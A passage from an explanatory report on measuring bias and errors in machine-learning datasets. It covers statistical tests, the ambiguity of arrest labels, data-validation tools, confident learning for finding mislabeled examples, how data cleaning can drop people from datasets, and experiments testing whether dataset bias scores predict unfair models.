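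These results rely on doubtful gender labels. Wang and colleagues selected images in which the person was too small to identify or a program could not detect a face. Annotators had labeled 77 percent of these people as male in COCO and 69 percent in OpenImages. In outdoor sports scenes, they chose "male" 2.9 times as often as "female". Some of the association between men and sports could therefore come from annotators who saw a sports field and guessed that the person was male.

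REVISE compares how common tags are in different countries. In a collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries, the tag "wildlife" is 86 times as common in Kiribati as elsewhere, and "mosque" is 30 times as common in Iran. The language and content of the tags suggest that visitors took most of the pictures in about 47 percent of the countries. Wang and colleagues point out that Iran may simply have more mosques. They call "bias" a contested term and leave the user to decide which patterns are harmful.

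Google's Know Your Data offered similar analyses on a website. In *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, Díaz and Denton (2021) used it on COCO Captions, which has more than 300,000 images with five written captions each. They first searched for words containing "-ing", a quick way to find activities. "Shopping" and "cooking" appeared more often with "woman" or "women", and "skateboarding" and "surfing" with "man" or "men".

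They then looked at words for physical attractiveness. If gender and the word "attractive" were unrelated, about 60 captions would combine "attractive" with "male", "man" or "boy". Only 12 do, so the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.2. For "female", "woman" or "girl", the ratio is 2.62. This difference comes at least partly from how annotators describe people, so adding more pictures of men would not be enough to correct it.

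Captions also seldom describe people in action as old. "Old" and "running" occur together less often than expected, and the images whose captions contain both words show several locomotives and no older people. An association between two words may therefore not be the one a user wants to measure, and someone has to look at the images to check.

Know Your Data worked with only a small set of image datasets, and Google has stopped developing its public code. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived by April 2024, with the last change in October 2022. Wang and colleagues released REVISE as open-source code that runs on the user's own computer and accepts any image dataset in the right format, so using it doesn't depend on a company maintaining a website.

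### Associations that arise by chance

Anyone who tests enough pairs of attributes will find some that are associated by chance. The usual safeguard is the p-value, the probability that unrelated columns would produce an association at least as strong as the one observed. A threshold of 0.05 flags one unrelated pair in 20. The two-year COMPAS file has 1,378 pairs of columns, so the test would flag about 69 even if none were related. Testing each of the 19,995 labels in OpenImages against gender would likewise produce about 1,000 false findings.

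The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,378 tests, the threshold is 0.000036. The table of 200 people has a p-value of about 0.00002, which is below the threshold. For 19,995 tests, the threshold is 0.0000025, and the same p-value is above it. The correction prevents nearly all false findings, but it makes a tool miss more real associations as the number of pairs it checks increases.

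The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those the tool reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 times its position in the list divided by the number of tests, and keeps everything up to that point. If the 1,000th of 19,995 p-values is 0.0025 or less, the method keeps at least 1,000 findings, including the table of 200 people. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the findings it keeps should be false.

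REVISE lets users sort findings by p-value, but Wang and colleagues mention no adjustment for the number of tests when they describe its measures. They also reported findings they had selected as interesting. Chance can't plausibly explain their largest results, such as finding 77 percent of airplanes in a class that should hold 20 percent. The evidence for their trends linking skin tone to particular scenes and objects is weaker, because they tested many categories at a significance threshold of 0.05 and chose examples that passed.

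Small samples can also inflate the score. Suppose 50 photographers each took four of the 200 pictures in a dataset, and the labels have nothing to do with who took them. With four pictures each, some photographers will by chance have mostly positive labels on their pictures, and others mostly negative ones. DataEval's NMI would average about 0.22, more than three times the score for the table of women and men. The documentation warns that the score isn't adjusted for chance. For Parity, it recommends at least five samples for every combination of factor and label.

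In very large datasets, the p-value is less useful than V. With half a million women and half a million men, a difference between 45.0 and 45.3 percent has a p-value of about 0.003, but its V is only 0.003. Parity therefore flags a factor only if V exceeds 0.3 and the p-value is below 0.05. Requiring both is sensible for large datasets but does little to prevent false flags in tiny ones. With 20 records, an association strong enough to pass the p-value test will usually pass the V test too, so about one unrelated factor in 20 would be flagged.

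A model may learn a chance association between a group and a label because it is in the data, even though it is not evidence about the wider population. Whether to discard the association therefore depends on what the user wants to know.

### Two worlds, one table

Suppose that an association is strong and not due to chance. Its cause is still unknown. Let the positive label be a new arrest, and let 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B have one. Leaving aside wrongful arrests, the share for each group is

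share arrested = share who offend × share of offenders whom the police arrest

Two very different worlds fit these numbers.

| | Offenders in A | Arrested | Offenders in B | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct differs | 80 | 75% (60 people) | 40 | 75% (30 people) |
| Policing differs | 80 | 75% (60 people) | 80 | 37.5% (30 people) |

In both worlds, the dataset has 60 arrests in A and 30 in B. The gap is 30 points, NMI is 0.067 and V is 0.30. Any other score computed from the table is also the same in both worlds, because the table is the same. But the two worlds require different decisions. If conduct differs, arrests are a fair guide to which group offends more, though injustice may still be a cause of the difference in conduct. If policing differs, a model that predicts arrests will rate people in A as twice as risky as people in B who are just as likely to offend.

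Prior arrests in the COMPAS data raise the same problem. Sun and colleagues suggest that a nutritional label for this column could include its correlations with the predicted attribute and with a protected attribute. They attribute the higher numbers for African Americans to policing practices and the effects of segregation in poor neighborhoods. This explanation may well be right, but it comes from knowledge about American policing, since the correlations would be the same if differences in conduct fully explained the higher numbers.

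Prior arrests predict new ones, but this doesn't show that the groups behave differently. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests both before and after the screening date, so old arrests would predict new ones even if everyone behaved alike.

More columns don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proved this for the closely related question of whether a model's score discriminates. It described two situations a lender might face. In one, repayment is associated with group membership, and a person's financial activity is a noisy sign of whether they will repay. The most accurate score uses group membership as well as financial activity, which amounts to profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score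 is wealth itself.

The numbers in the example make the two situations statistically identical. In both, 88 percent of one group repay, and their scores form a bell curve centered on 2. The scores of the other 12 percent form a bell curve centered on 0. In the other group, 88 percent don't repay, and their scores form a bell curve centered on −2. The scores of the 12 percent who do repay form a bell curve centered on 0. Group, repayment and score therefore occur in the same combinations equally often, and no test based on them can distinguish profiling from the use of wealth. Adding the separate features to the test doesn't help, because wealth in one situation has the same values as group plus financial activity in the other. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the columns mean or making assumptions about what causes what.

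*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) applies this conclusion to every fairness criterion that depends only on how often the values occur together. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves a similar theorem for measures that treat some features, such as job requirements, as legitimate grounds for a difference.

Ceccon and colleagues tried to detect biased labels without outside data. They train a model and measure how reliably it ranks people with a positive label above people with a negative one, both within each group and between groups. If labels in one group have been wrongly changed, the model should rank people in that group less reliably. To test the idea, they changed positive labels to negative ones in the disadvantaged group. Their score rose on nearly every dataset as they changed more labels, but on COMPAS the increase was "barely noticeable". They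 concede that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from data that accurately reflects differences between groups.

A similar method for medical images has the same weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for places where a model's outlines differ from the annotators'. A difference may come from a biased annotation, but also from a model error or a difficult image. If the bias is severe, the model can learn to reproduce it, so the audit underestimates the problem. The paper recommends having experts verify at least some of the annotations.

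### What it takes to tell the worlds apart

Outside data can separate the effects of conduct from those of policing if it measures conduct independently of the police and includes people they didn't stop. Such data is rare, but it exists for speeding. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The drivers' phones sent their location and speed to Lyft every ten seconds, and the researchers matched this information to the state's records of speeding violations, as Beckwith explains in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*.

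Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers traveling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offenses didn't explain the gap. This is strong evidence of unequal policing, because the drivers' phones recorded speed whether or not an officer was watching. The study needed data from a company that tracked its drivers, access to government records, and a model that predicted each driver's race from information such as their photograph, name and address.

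For violent crime, by contrast, outside data don't suggest that the police arrested black offenders far more readily than others once they knew of a crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests in 2018 with a survey in which victims described their attackers. Black people were 29 percent of the offenders in the survey, 35 percent of those in incidents reported to the police, and 33 percent of the people arrested for violent crimes.

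*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 states. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The police made an arrest in 56 percent of cases with a white offender and 42 percent of cases with a black offender. The gap was large for aggravated assault (62 against 44 percent) and robbery (36 against 19 percent), but small for rape (27 against 25 percent).

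Much of this difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89 percent of the offenders in simple assaults were black, and 26 percent of the cases led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57 percent were black, and the arrest rate was 54 percent. Within each area, the police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But a dataset covering the whole state would still miss more of the assaults by black offenders. Correcting that statistical error would strengthen the association between race and label, so reducing one kind of bias can increase another.

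Even this evidence can't fully correct arrest data. The evidence leaves out unreported crimes, may include wrongful arrests, and may lack cases that some police departments didn't record. Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race, but the size and direction of the effect changed with the set of crimes they analyzed. They also cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses.

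This makes prior arrests in COMPAS especially hard to interpret. The column is a single count that doesn't separate assault arrests from drug arrests, although policing may bias the two in opposite directions. Correcting it would require a breakdown by offense and evidence about policing where and when the arrests happened. The Lyft study covers the same state, but a different offense and a later period.

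Causal assumptions can take the place of the missing data. If an analyst assumes that the police arrest the same share of offenders in both groups, the table of 60 and 30 arrests implies that twice as many people offend in A. If the analyst assumes that both groups offend at the same rate, the same table implies that offenders in A are twice as likely to be arrested. Either assumption gives an answer only because it supplies the number in dispute. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) recommends drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. The diagram lets other people see the assumptions and look for evidence against them, though it doesn't prove that they are true.

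Some methods estimate what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to another group. These counterfactual measures can distinguish cases that look identical in the data, but *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* acknowledges that they are hard to apply in practice. Nobody observes the same defendant as both black and white, so the estimate again depends on a causal model.

That model can also leave out the true cause. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a missing column can lead a hiring model to penalize women, much as biased past decisions can, although people usually blame the decisions. Suppose male applicants are more likely than female applicants to have a relevant qualification that is missing from the data. Hobbies that are more common among men will then partly stand in for it, and the model will favor applicants with those hobbies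 even if every label is right. Recording the qualification could remove this penalty, but correcting past decisions would not.

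## Correctness of records and labels

Errors in the records can also create an association between group and label. If a clerk attached other people's arrests to defendants' files more often for one group, that group's recorded arrest rate would change even if nobody behaved or policed differently.

A correct record is valid and accurate, and its label measures what the task needs. A record is valid if it obeys the stated rules, so a defendant's age of 200 is invalid. It is accurate if its values are true, so an age of 43 for someone who is 34 is valid but inaccurate. A correctly recorded arrest is valid and accurate, but it may be a poor measure of who commits crimes. Software can test validity almost completely and accuracy only in part, but it can hardly test whether a label measures what the task needs.

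### Rules for valid records

Great Expectations, Deequ and Evidently are open-source programs that test data against rules. Great Expectations calls a rule an "expectation", and one for the COMPAS data might look like this:

ExpectColumnValuesToBeBetween(column="age", min_value=18, max_value=100, mostly=0.99)

The data passes if at least 99 percent of the ages present are from 18 to 100. Empty cells are excluded, so they need a separate rule. Deequ runs what its makers call "unit tests for data" on very large tables before other programs use them. The tool Evidently focuses on monitoring and can flag when the values in a new batch of data have drifted from those in an earlier one.

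The 99 percent tolerance is practical for messy data, but it can hide a problem that affects a small group. Suppose 8 of 1,000 defendants are Native American and a faulty form recorded all their ages as 0. The other 992 ages are valid, so the data passes at 99.2 percent. Running the same rule separately for each group would reveal the fault.

A field can also contain an accepted value that gives no information, which a check for empty cells would miss. For example, England's emergency departments can record a patient's ethnicity as "Not Known" or "Not Stated". *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* reports that about 15 percent of records lack valid ethnicity information, mostly because of these two codes.

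*Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter et al., 2026) compares the three open-source programs with three commercial ones, using criteria based on the needs of partner companies. Most criteria have levels from 0 to 3. For rules, level 1 means simple conditions such as "not empty", level 2 adds business logic such as "a ZIP code has four digits", and level 3 adds combinations such as "an email address or a phone number". For duplicates, level 3 means the tool can match two records of the same person despite a misspelled name.

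| Criterion | Great Expectations | Deequ | Evidently | Informatica | Experian | Ataccama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining rules | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding duplicates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Writing rules with a language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Combining results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stating uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the six tools uses a language model to check the data itself, though one might catch errors that pass a simple rule but that a person would notice. The open-source tools also don't measure uncertainty, and the commercial ones do so only for duplicates, in rough categories such as "probable" and "possible". An age of 101 and an age of 200 therefore fail the example rule in the same way, though the first may well be correct.

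Rehberger and colleagues rated the tools from public documentation, consulted in November 2025, without running them. The ratings therefore reflect what vendors describe, not how many errors the software finds. The researchers give Informatica the top mark for writing rules with a language model, which is puzzling because they write elsewhere that its suggestions come from profiling results instead of interactive prompts.

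### Language models that write the rules

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that goes further than these products by generating the rules itself. It first sets aside rows that look statistically unusual. A language model then uses the remaining rows to propose rules, such as that a "state" column must contain a two-letter code from an official list. A second model turns each rule into a short program, which the system runs on the whole table. This takes much less computation than asking a language model about every cell.

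To test it, Akella and colleagues took ten clean tables and planted typing errors, missing values, swapped cells and random noise in 10, 20 or 30 percent of the cells. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong cells that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper reports that the system had the best score in 26 of the 30 tests, but its results table supports only 25, including one tie. On soil-moisture data it scored 0.80 at every noise level, while no other method exceeded 0.08. On tax records it never scored above 0.34. These are good results for planted errors, many of which break some pattern in the table, but they are weaker evidence of how well the system detects false values that look ordinary.

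The system can also flag valid but rare values as errors. For a hospital dataset, the language model wrote one rule that gender must be "Male" or "Female" and another that also allowed "Other". Akella and colleagues explain that the model was given different samples of the data, and that some might not include anyone recorded as "Other". They added a step in which a language model looks for conflicting rules and recommends which to discard. But if no sample included such a person, it would find no conflict, and the software would flag every "Other" as invalid. Setting aside unusual rows makes this more likely, but when the researchers stopped doing so, the score on the noisiest soil data fell from 0.80 to 0.04.

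*TabClean* (2026) takes a similar approach to repairs by having language models write reusable cleaning programs instead of correcting each cell individually. A program at least treats the same value the same way each time. By contrast, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) found that when language models read a table directly, changing how it is presented can affect which errors they detect, even when the right answer stays the same.

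### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

Checking whether a value is true requires something to compare it with. ProPublica's reporters used court records for their 400 cases, but most datasets have nothing equivalent. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that compares labels with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset. For example, if a model trained on thousands of pages assigns a very high probability to "memo" for a page labeled "letter", someone should look at that page again.

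Suppose there are ten scanned pages, five labeled "letter" and five labeled "memo". The software divides the pages into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no page's own label influences its prediction. The model gives these probabilities:

| Label | Probability of "letter" | Probability of "memo" |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 |
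| Memo | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |

Next, the software sets a threshold for each label. Pages labeled "letter" have an average probability of 0.7 of being letters, so the threshold for "letter" is 0.7. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.6 for "memo".

It then counts the pages that reach a threshold. Of the five labeled "letter", three count as letters, one counts as a memo because its probability of "memo" is 0.8, and one reaches neither threshold. Of the five labeled "memo", three count as memos and two reach neither threshold. One of those two has a 0.6 probability of being a letter. Comparing labels with predictions would flag it, but confident learning doesn't because 0.6 is below the threshold for letters.

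Finally, the software scales the counts up to include the pages it left out. Among the pages labeled "letter", the counts of 3 and 1 become 3.75 and 1.25, which add up to 5. The software therefore estimates that 1.25 of the ten labels, or 12.5 percent, are wrong. It flags about that many pages, starting with the most suspicious, which here is the "letter" with a probability of 0.2. The user can correct the label or delete the page, then train the model again.

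The method assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the true label, as *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. In the example, every real memo must be equally likely to end up labeled "letter". This assumption often fails for data about people. If managers underrate good workers mainly in one group, the errors depend on the group as well. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) therefore applies the method to each group separately. In tests with known true labels, the separate application found wrong labels much more accurately than the standard method, especially in the disadvantaged group.

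### Label errors in well-known datasets

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used confident learning to audit ten popular test sets, which researchers use to compare finished models. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Paid workers checked the flagged examples and confirmed that about half were mislabeled.

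The true figure for ImageNet seems to be about twice as high. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team relabel all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8 percent show objects from none of the 1,000 categories. The new labels aren't perfect either. When the team reconsidered difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they accepted the model's answer about half the time.

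People also disagree about what counts as an error, so there is no single correct error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with an earlier set made by other people. The error rate of the original labels is 11.1 percent when judged against the new labels and 15.7 percent when judged against the earlier set. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 percent of images.

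Guo also tested how well a model's mistakes point to bad labels. There were 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61 percent of those with a clear verdict were mislabeled. These images are a good place to look for errors, but they contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. Deleting them all would also remove hundreds of correctly labeled images, some of which are hard to recognize.

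The most thorough recent audit covers RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven volunteers spent about two years inspecting every page. They found label errors on 10.5 percent of pages: 5.2 percent fit no category, 3.8 percent belong in a different one, and 1.5 percent fit more than one. The error rate was 1.5 percent for résumés and 31.3 percent for letters.

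Larson and Leach used this rare full human review to test confident learning. They ran it on the 40,000 test pages with the predictions of 11 models. The review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of these pages, but confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0 percent. It found 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the bad labels, and about half of the pages it flagged were labeled correctly. It was worst at finding bad labels when it used the most accurate model's predictions.

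Confident learning did badly because the errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Nobody had published definitions of the categories, so many memos carry the label "letter" in both the training and test data. A good model learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels. An extreme case is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". Most copies carry the label "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy in the test set. Confident learning is therefore better at finding occasional slips than consistent mistakes, and prejudice in labels is likely to be consistent.

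Estimating how many labels are wrong is much easier than finding them all. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a typical audit of about 31,000 ImageNet labels needed 1,394 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate from 16,000 pages, and the full review of the training data raised that estimate by less than one percentage point. But a sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate may include too few records from a small group to estimate that group's rate.

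### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A dataset with no false entries can still have a label that measures the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 50,000 black and white patients at one hospital.

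The programs were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm's label was the cost of a patient's care over the next year. Cost is an attractive label because insurers record it carefully and sick people tend to cost more. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races and did not take race as an input.

But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Medical bills depend partly on access, just as arrest records depend partly on policing. The algorithm therefore gave black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrollment, black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that black patients made up 17.7 percent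 of this group, but would have made up 46.5 percent if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

None of the checks described so far would have caught this problem. The costs were valid numbers and matched the bills. Confident learning would not have flagged them, because a model could predict them well. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing cost with other measures of health, including the number of chronic illnesses and laboratory results such as blood sugar. Software can make that comparison, but only if the dataset contains a second measure of health and somebody knows that the task is to estimate need.

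They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness count is also imperfect, because the records include only diagnosed illnesses, and people with poor access to care are more likely to go undiagnosed.

### How cleaning can remove people

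Deleting the incomplete, unusual or suspicious records that a tool finds is the easiest response, but it can make the dataset less representative as well as more correct.

Deleting incomplete rows does little harm to representativeness if values are missing purely by chance. But *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) notes that the likelihood of a missing value is often tied to people's social and economic status. In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of deleting such rows in a case study of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the case study, a hypothetical research team wants to know whether heart damage makes these patients more likely to die, so it keeps only those with a result for troponin, a protein that signals such damage.

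| | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 17,161 | 1,094 | 6.4% |
| White | 13,387 (78.0%) | 933 (85.3%) | 7.0% |
| Black | 1,810 (10.5%) | 102 (9.3%) | 5.6% |
| Hispanic | 666 (3.9%) | 11 (1.0%) | 1.7% |

White patients were about four times as likely as Hispanic patients to remain, but a representativeness score would barely reflect this. The total variation distance between the racial and ethnic shares before and after is only 0.07, which gives a score of 0.93. That is well within Hadfield and Konya's "excellent" range, even though 11 Hispanic patients are too few to learn much from.

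The software Equiflow draws a diagram of how a dataset's makeup changes with each exclusion. It also calculates a standardized difference between consecutive steps, and its developers, Ellen and colleagues, suggest that anything above 0.1 may be meaningful. Requiring a troponin value produced a difference of 0.2 for race and ethnicity. A user who saw this could fill in the missing values or limit the study's conclusions.

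Some much larger datasets show the same tendency. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of 19 common filters for "complete data" on four collections with about 12 million patients in total. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical center, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of black patients than of white patients, although with four million patients even a small difference can be statistically significant. The filters removed the largest share of patients from those with no recorded race, who made up more than a third of the Cedars-Sinai total, so the true loss in each racial group is unknown. In All of Us, a national research program that deliberately recruits underrepresented groups, the filters changed the balance between groups very little.

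Deleting outliers can remove correct records from a group because the group is small. Suppose a hospital's records cover adults, whose pulse averages 75 beats a minute, and infants, whose pulse averages 135, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A common rule treats any value more than three standard deviations from the average as an outlier, with both figures calculated across all patients. If 2 percent of the patients are infants, the upper limit is about 115 and the rule removes 97 percent of the infants' readings. If 10 percent are infants, the overall average and spread are larger, so the limit rises to about 143 and the rule removes only about 22 percent of the infants' readings.

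Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues checked whether suspected errors were more common in disadvantaged groups in five datasets that fairness researchers often use (*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*). Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. Outliers showed no consistent pattern. Confident learning flagged labels more often in the privileged group in most cases, so deleting those records would usually have removed a smaller share of the disadvantaged group. But nobody knows the true labels in these datasets, and Guha and colleagues suspect that the detectors may be missing errors in disadvantaged groups.

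They then trained more than 26,000 models to see how automatic repairs affect fairness. One of their measures, equal opportunity, compares how often the model approves deserving people in each group, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. Replacing outliers with typical values widened the gap between groups on this measure in 49 percent of the tests and narrowed it in 4 percent. It also reduced accuracy in nearly half of the tests. Reversing suspicious labels improved equal opportunity in 17 of 21 tests, but it often worsened another measure, which compares what share of the approved people in each group deserved approval.

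Filling in missing values wasn't reliably better than deleting incomplete rows from the training data. It made equal opportunity worse in 37 percent of the tests and better in 15 percent. For categorical columns, entering a constant that marks the value as missing helped most, because it lets the model treat those records differently. In the California census data, for example, occupation is missing for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them. Deleting incomplete rows would remove them from the data, and filling in the most common occupation would wrongly record them as having that job.

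## How well dataset scores predict unfairness in trained models

Every check that runs before training relies on the assumption that a dataset with a worse score will produce a worse model. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less can be more* that most researchers working on reducing bias take this for granted, although little is known about how bias in the data affects the trained model. To test the assumption, researchers can make many versions of one dataset that differ only in their bias and train the same kind of model on each. Comparing existing datasets wouldn't settle the matter, because they also differ in size, quality and much else.

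### Planting bias in a collection of faces

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Biased Heritage*. They used AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet with labels for seven expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral. AffectNet doesn't record who the people are, so the researchers used the FairFace model to estimate each person's gender and race. They then discarded images until every group had the same number of pictures of each expression. From this balanced set they drew smaller datasets with one of three planted biases:

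- Representational bias: they varied the share of women, or of white people, from 0 to 100 percent, by the same amount for every expression.
- Stereotypical bias in one expression: they varied the group's share only among the happy faces.
- Stereotypical bias in two expressions: they raised the group's share among the angry faces and lowered it among the sad ones, or the reverse.

The researchers applied each bias at 11 strengths, for both gender and race, which produced 66 datasets. Size and mix of expressions were the same across all the gender datasets, and across all the race datasets. The researchers trained a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on each dataset. They ran the whole process three times to reduce the effect of chance, and tested all 198 models on the same 3,488 images.

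Four of the six measures used to score the datasets assess representational bias. Two of these use entropy, and the other two compare the groups' shares with an equal split, using the same formula as the Global Representativeness Index. The remaining two measures assess stereotypical bias. One is Cramér's V, and the other measures how far the mix of people for each expression differs from the mix in the rest of the data.

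Another seven measures scored the models' unfairness. One, based on demographic parity, compares how often a model would predict each expression for different groups if all groups showed the expressions equally often. Another, overall disparity, uses recall, the share of faces with a given expression that the model labels correctly. If a model recognizes anger in 80 percent of angry men and 60 percent of angry women, the disparity for "angry" is 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent.

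The researchers then calculated rank correlations separately for gender and for race, and averaged the two. An average of 1 would mean that a dataset measure and a model measure ranked the cases identically, both for gender and for race.

| Dataset measure | Datasets compared | Rank correlation with model unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | All | Above 0.53 for every model measure, highest for demographic parity (0.70) |
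| Other stereotypical measure | All | Above 0.48 for every model measure |
| Four representational measures | All | Slightly negative, never beyond −0.15 |
| Similarity to an equal split | Only those with representational bias | 0.83 for overall disparity, very weak for two other measures |

Cramér's V is therefore informative, but even its best correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in the models' ranks (0.70² = 0.49). The planted biases are also extreme. In the most biased datasets, every happy face is a woman's, whereas V for gender in the original AffectNet is only 0.19. Real datasets cover a narrower range, so V would probably rank them less reliably.

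The representational measures did poorly partly because the experiments were pooled. The datasets with the most representational bias had no stereotypical bias, and their models were among the least unfair. Within the experiment that used those datasets, the similarity measure predicted overall disparity well. But a real dataset will usually have both kinds of bias, and the stronger effect of stereotypical bias can hide the effect of representational bias.

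Evenness measures are also flawed because they include only the groups that are present. A dataset in which everyone is white is perfectly even by one of these measures. When the researchers excluded datasets with missing groups, the evenness scores became about as useful as the other representational scores.

Bias in the data also made the models less accurate. The error rate rose by up to 5 percent when there were no women among the faces with the biased expression. The test images were much less biased than the training images, so a model that had learned the planted bias made more mistakes. In this test, the fairer models were therefore also more accurate, although people often assume that fairness reduces accuracy.

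### Why associations do more damage than missing groups

*Less can be more* had already compared the two kinds of bias for gender, using 88 versions of AffectNet with about 117,000 images each. When the training data included no women, recall was on average only 6 points lower for women than for men. When it included no men, recall was 7 points lower for men than for women. The largest gap was 24 points, for angry women's faces when the training data included no women.

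Stereotypical bias had a much larger effect. When every angry face in the training data was a man's and the other expressions stayed balanced, recall for angry faces was 44 points lower for women than for men. When every neutral face was a man's, the gap for neutral faces was 69 points. Milder bias produced smaller gaps, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found no threshold below which it had no effect.

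Their suggested explanation is that a model trained only on pictures of men can still learn what anger looks like and identify it in women, as long as men and women express anger in similar ways. Gender can't help it predict the labels, because gender is the same in every picture. But if the dataset includes women and none of them is angry, gender becomes a clue, and the model will make fewer mistakes in training if it never labels a woman "angry". This would also explain why recall for women's other expressions improved slightly, since the model was less likely to mistake them for anger.

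The explanation holds only if the groups are alike. When they differ, leaving one group out can cause serious harm, as it did for the Hispanic women in the COMPAS data.

The 2025 experiments also revealed a weakness in Cramér's V. It was higher for the datasets with bias in happy faces than for those with bias in both angry and sad faces, but most of the fairness measures ranked the resulting models the other way round. Class sizes probably explain much of this. In the gender datasets, about 46 percent of the faces are happy and only 15 percent are angry or sad. V is calculated from image counts, so it reaches 0.56 if every happy face is a woman's, but only about 0.39 if every angry face is a woman's and every sad face is a man's. The fairness measures give all seven expressions equal weight, so two small classes count for more than one large one. The other stereotypical measure also misranked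 the datasets. Using either score to choose between two datasets could therefore lead to the less fair model, so comparing the groups' shares label by label is safer.

### What image–text models learn from web data

Label-by-label comparison has worked fairly well for much larger models. CLIP, a widely used type of model, learns to match pictures with captions by giving both embeddings in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a caption that describes it. Some CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

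Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the captioned pictures that matched the word and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They also measured how much closer CLIP places each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight-line fit predicting this difference from the share of women accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used to test CLIP. They then counted how often Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, drew women for each word, and the share of women in the dataset accounted for about 64 percent of the variation.

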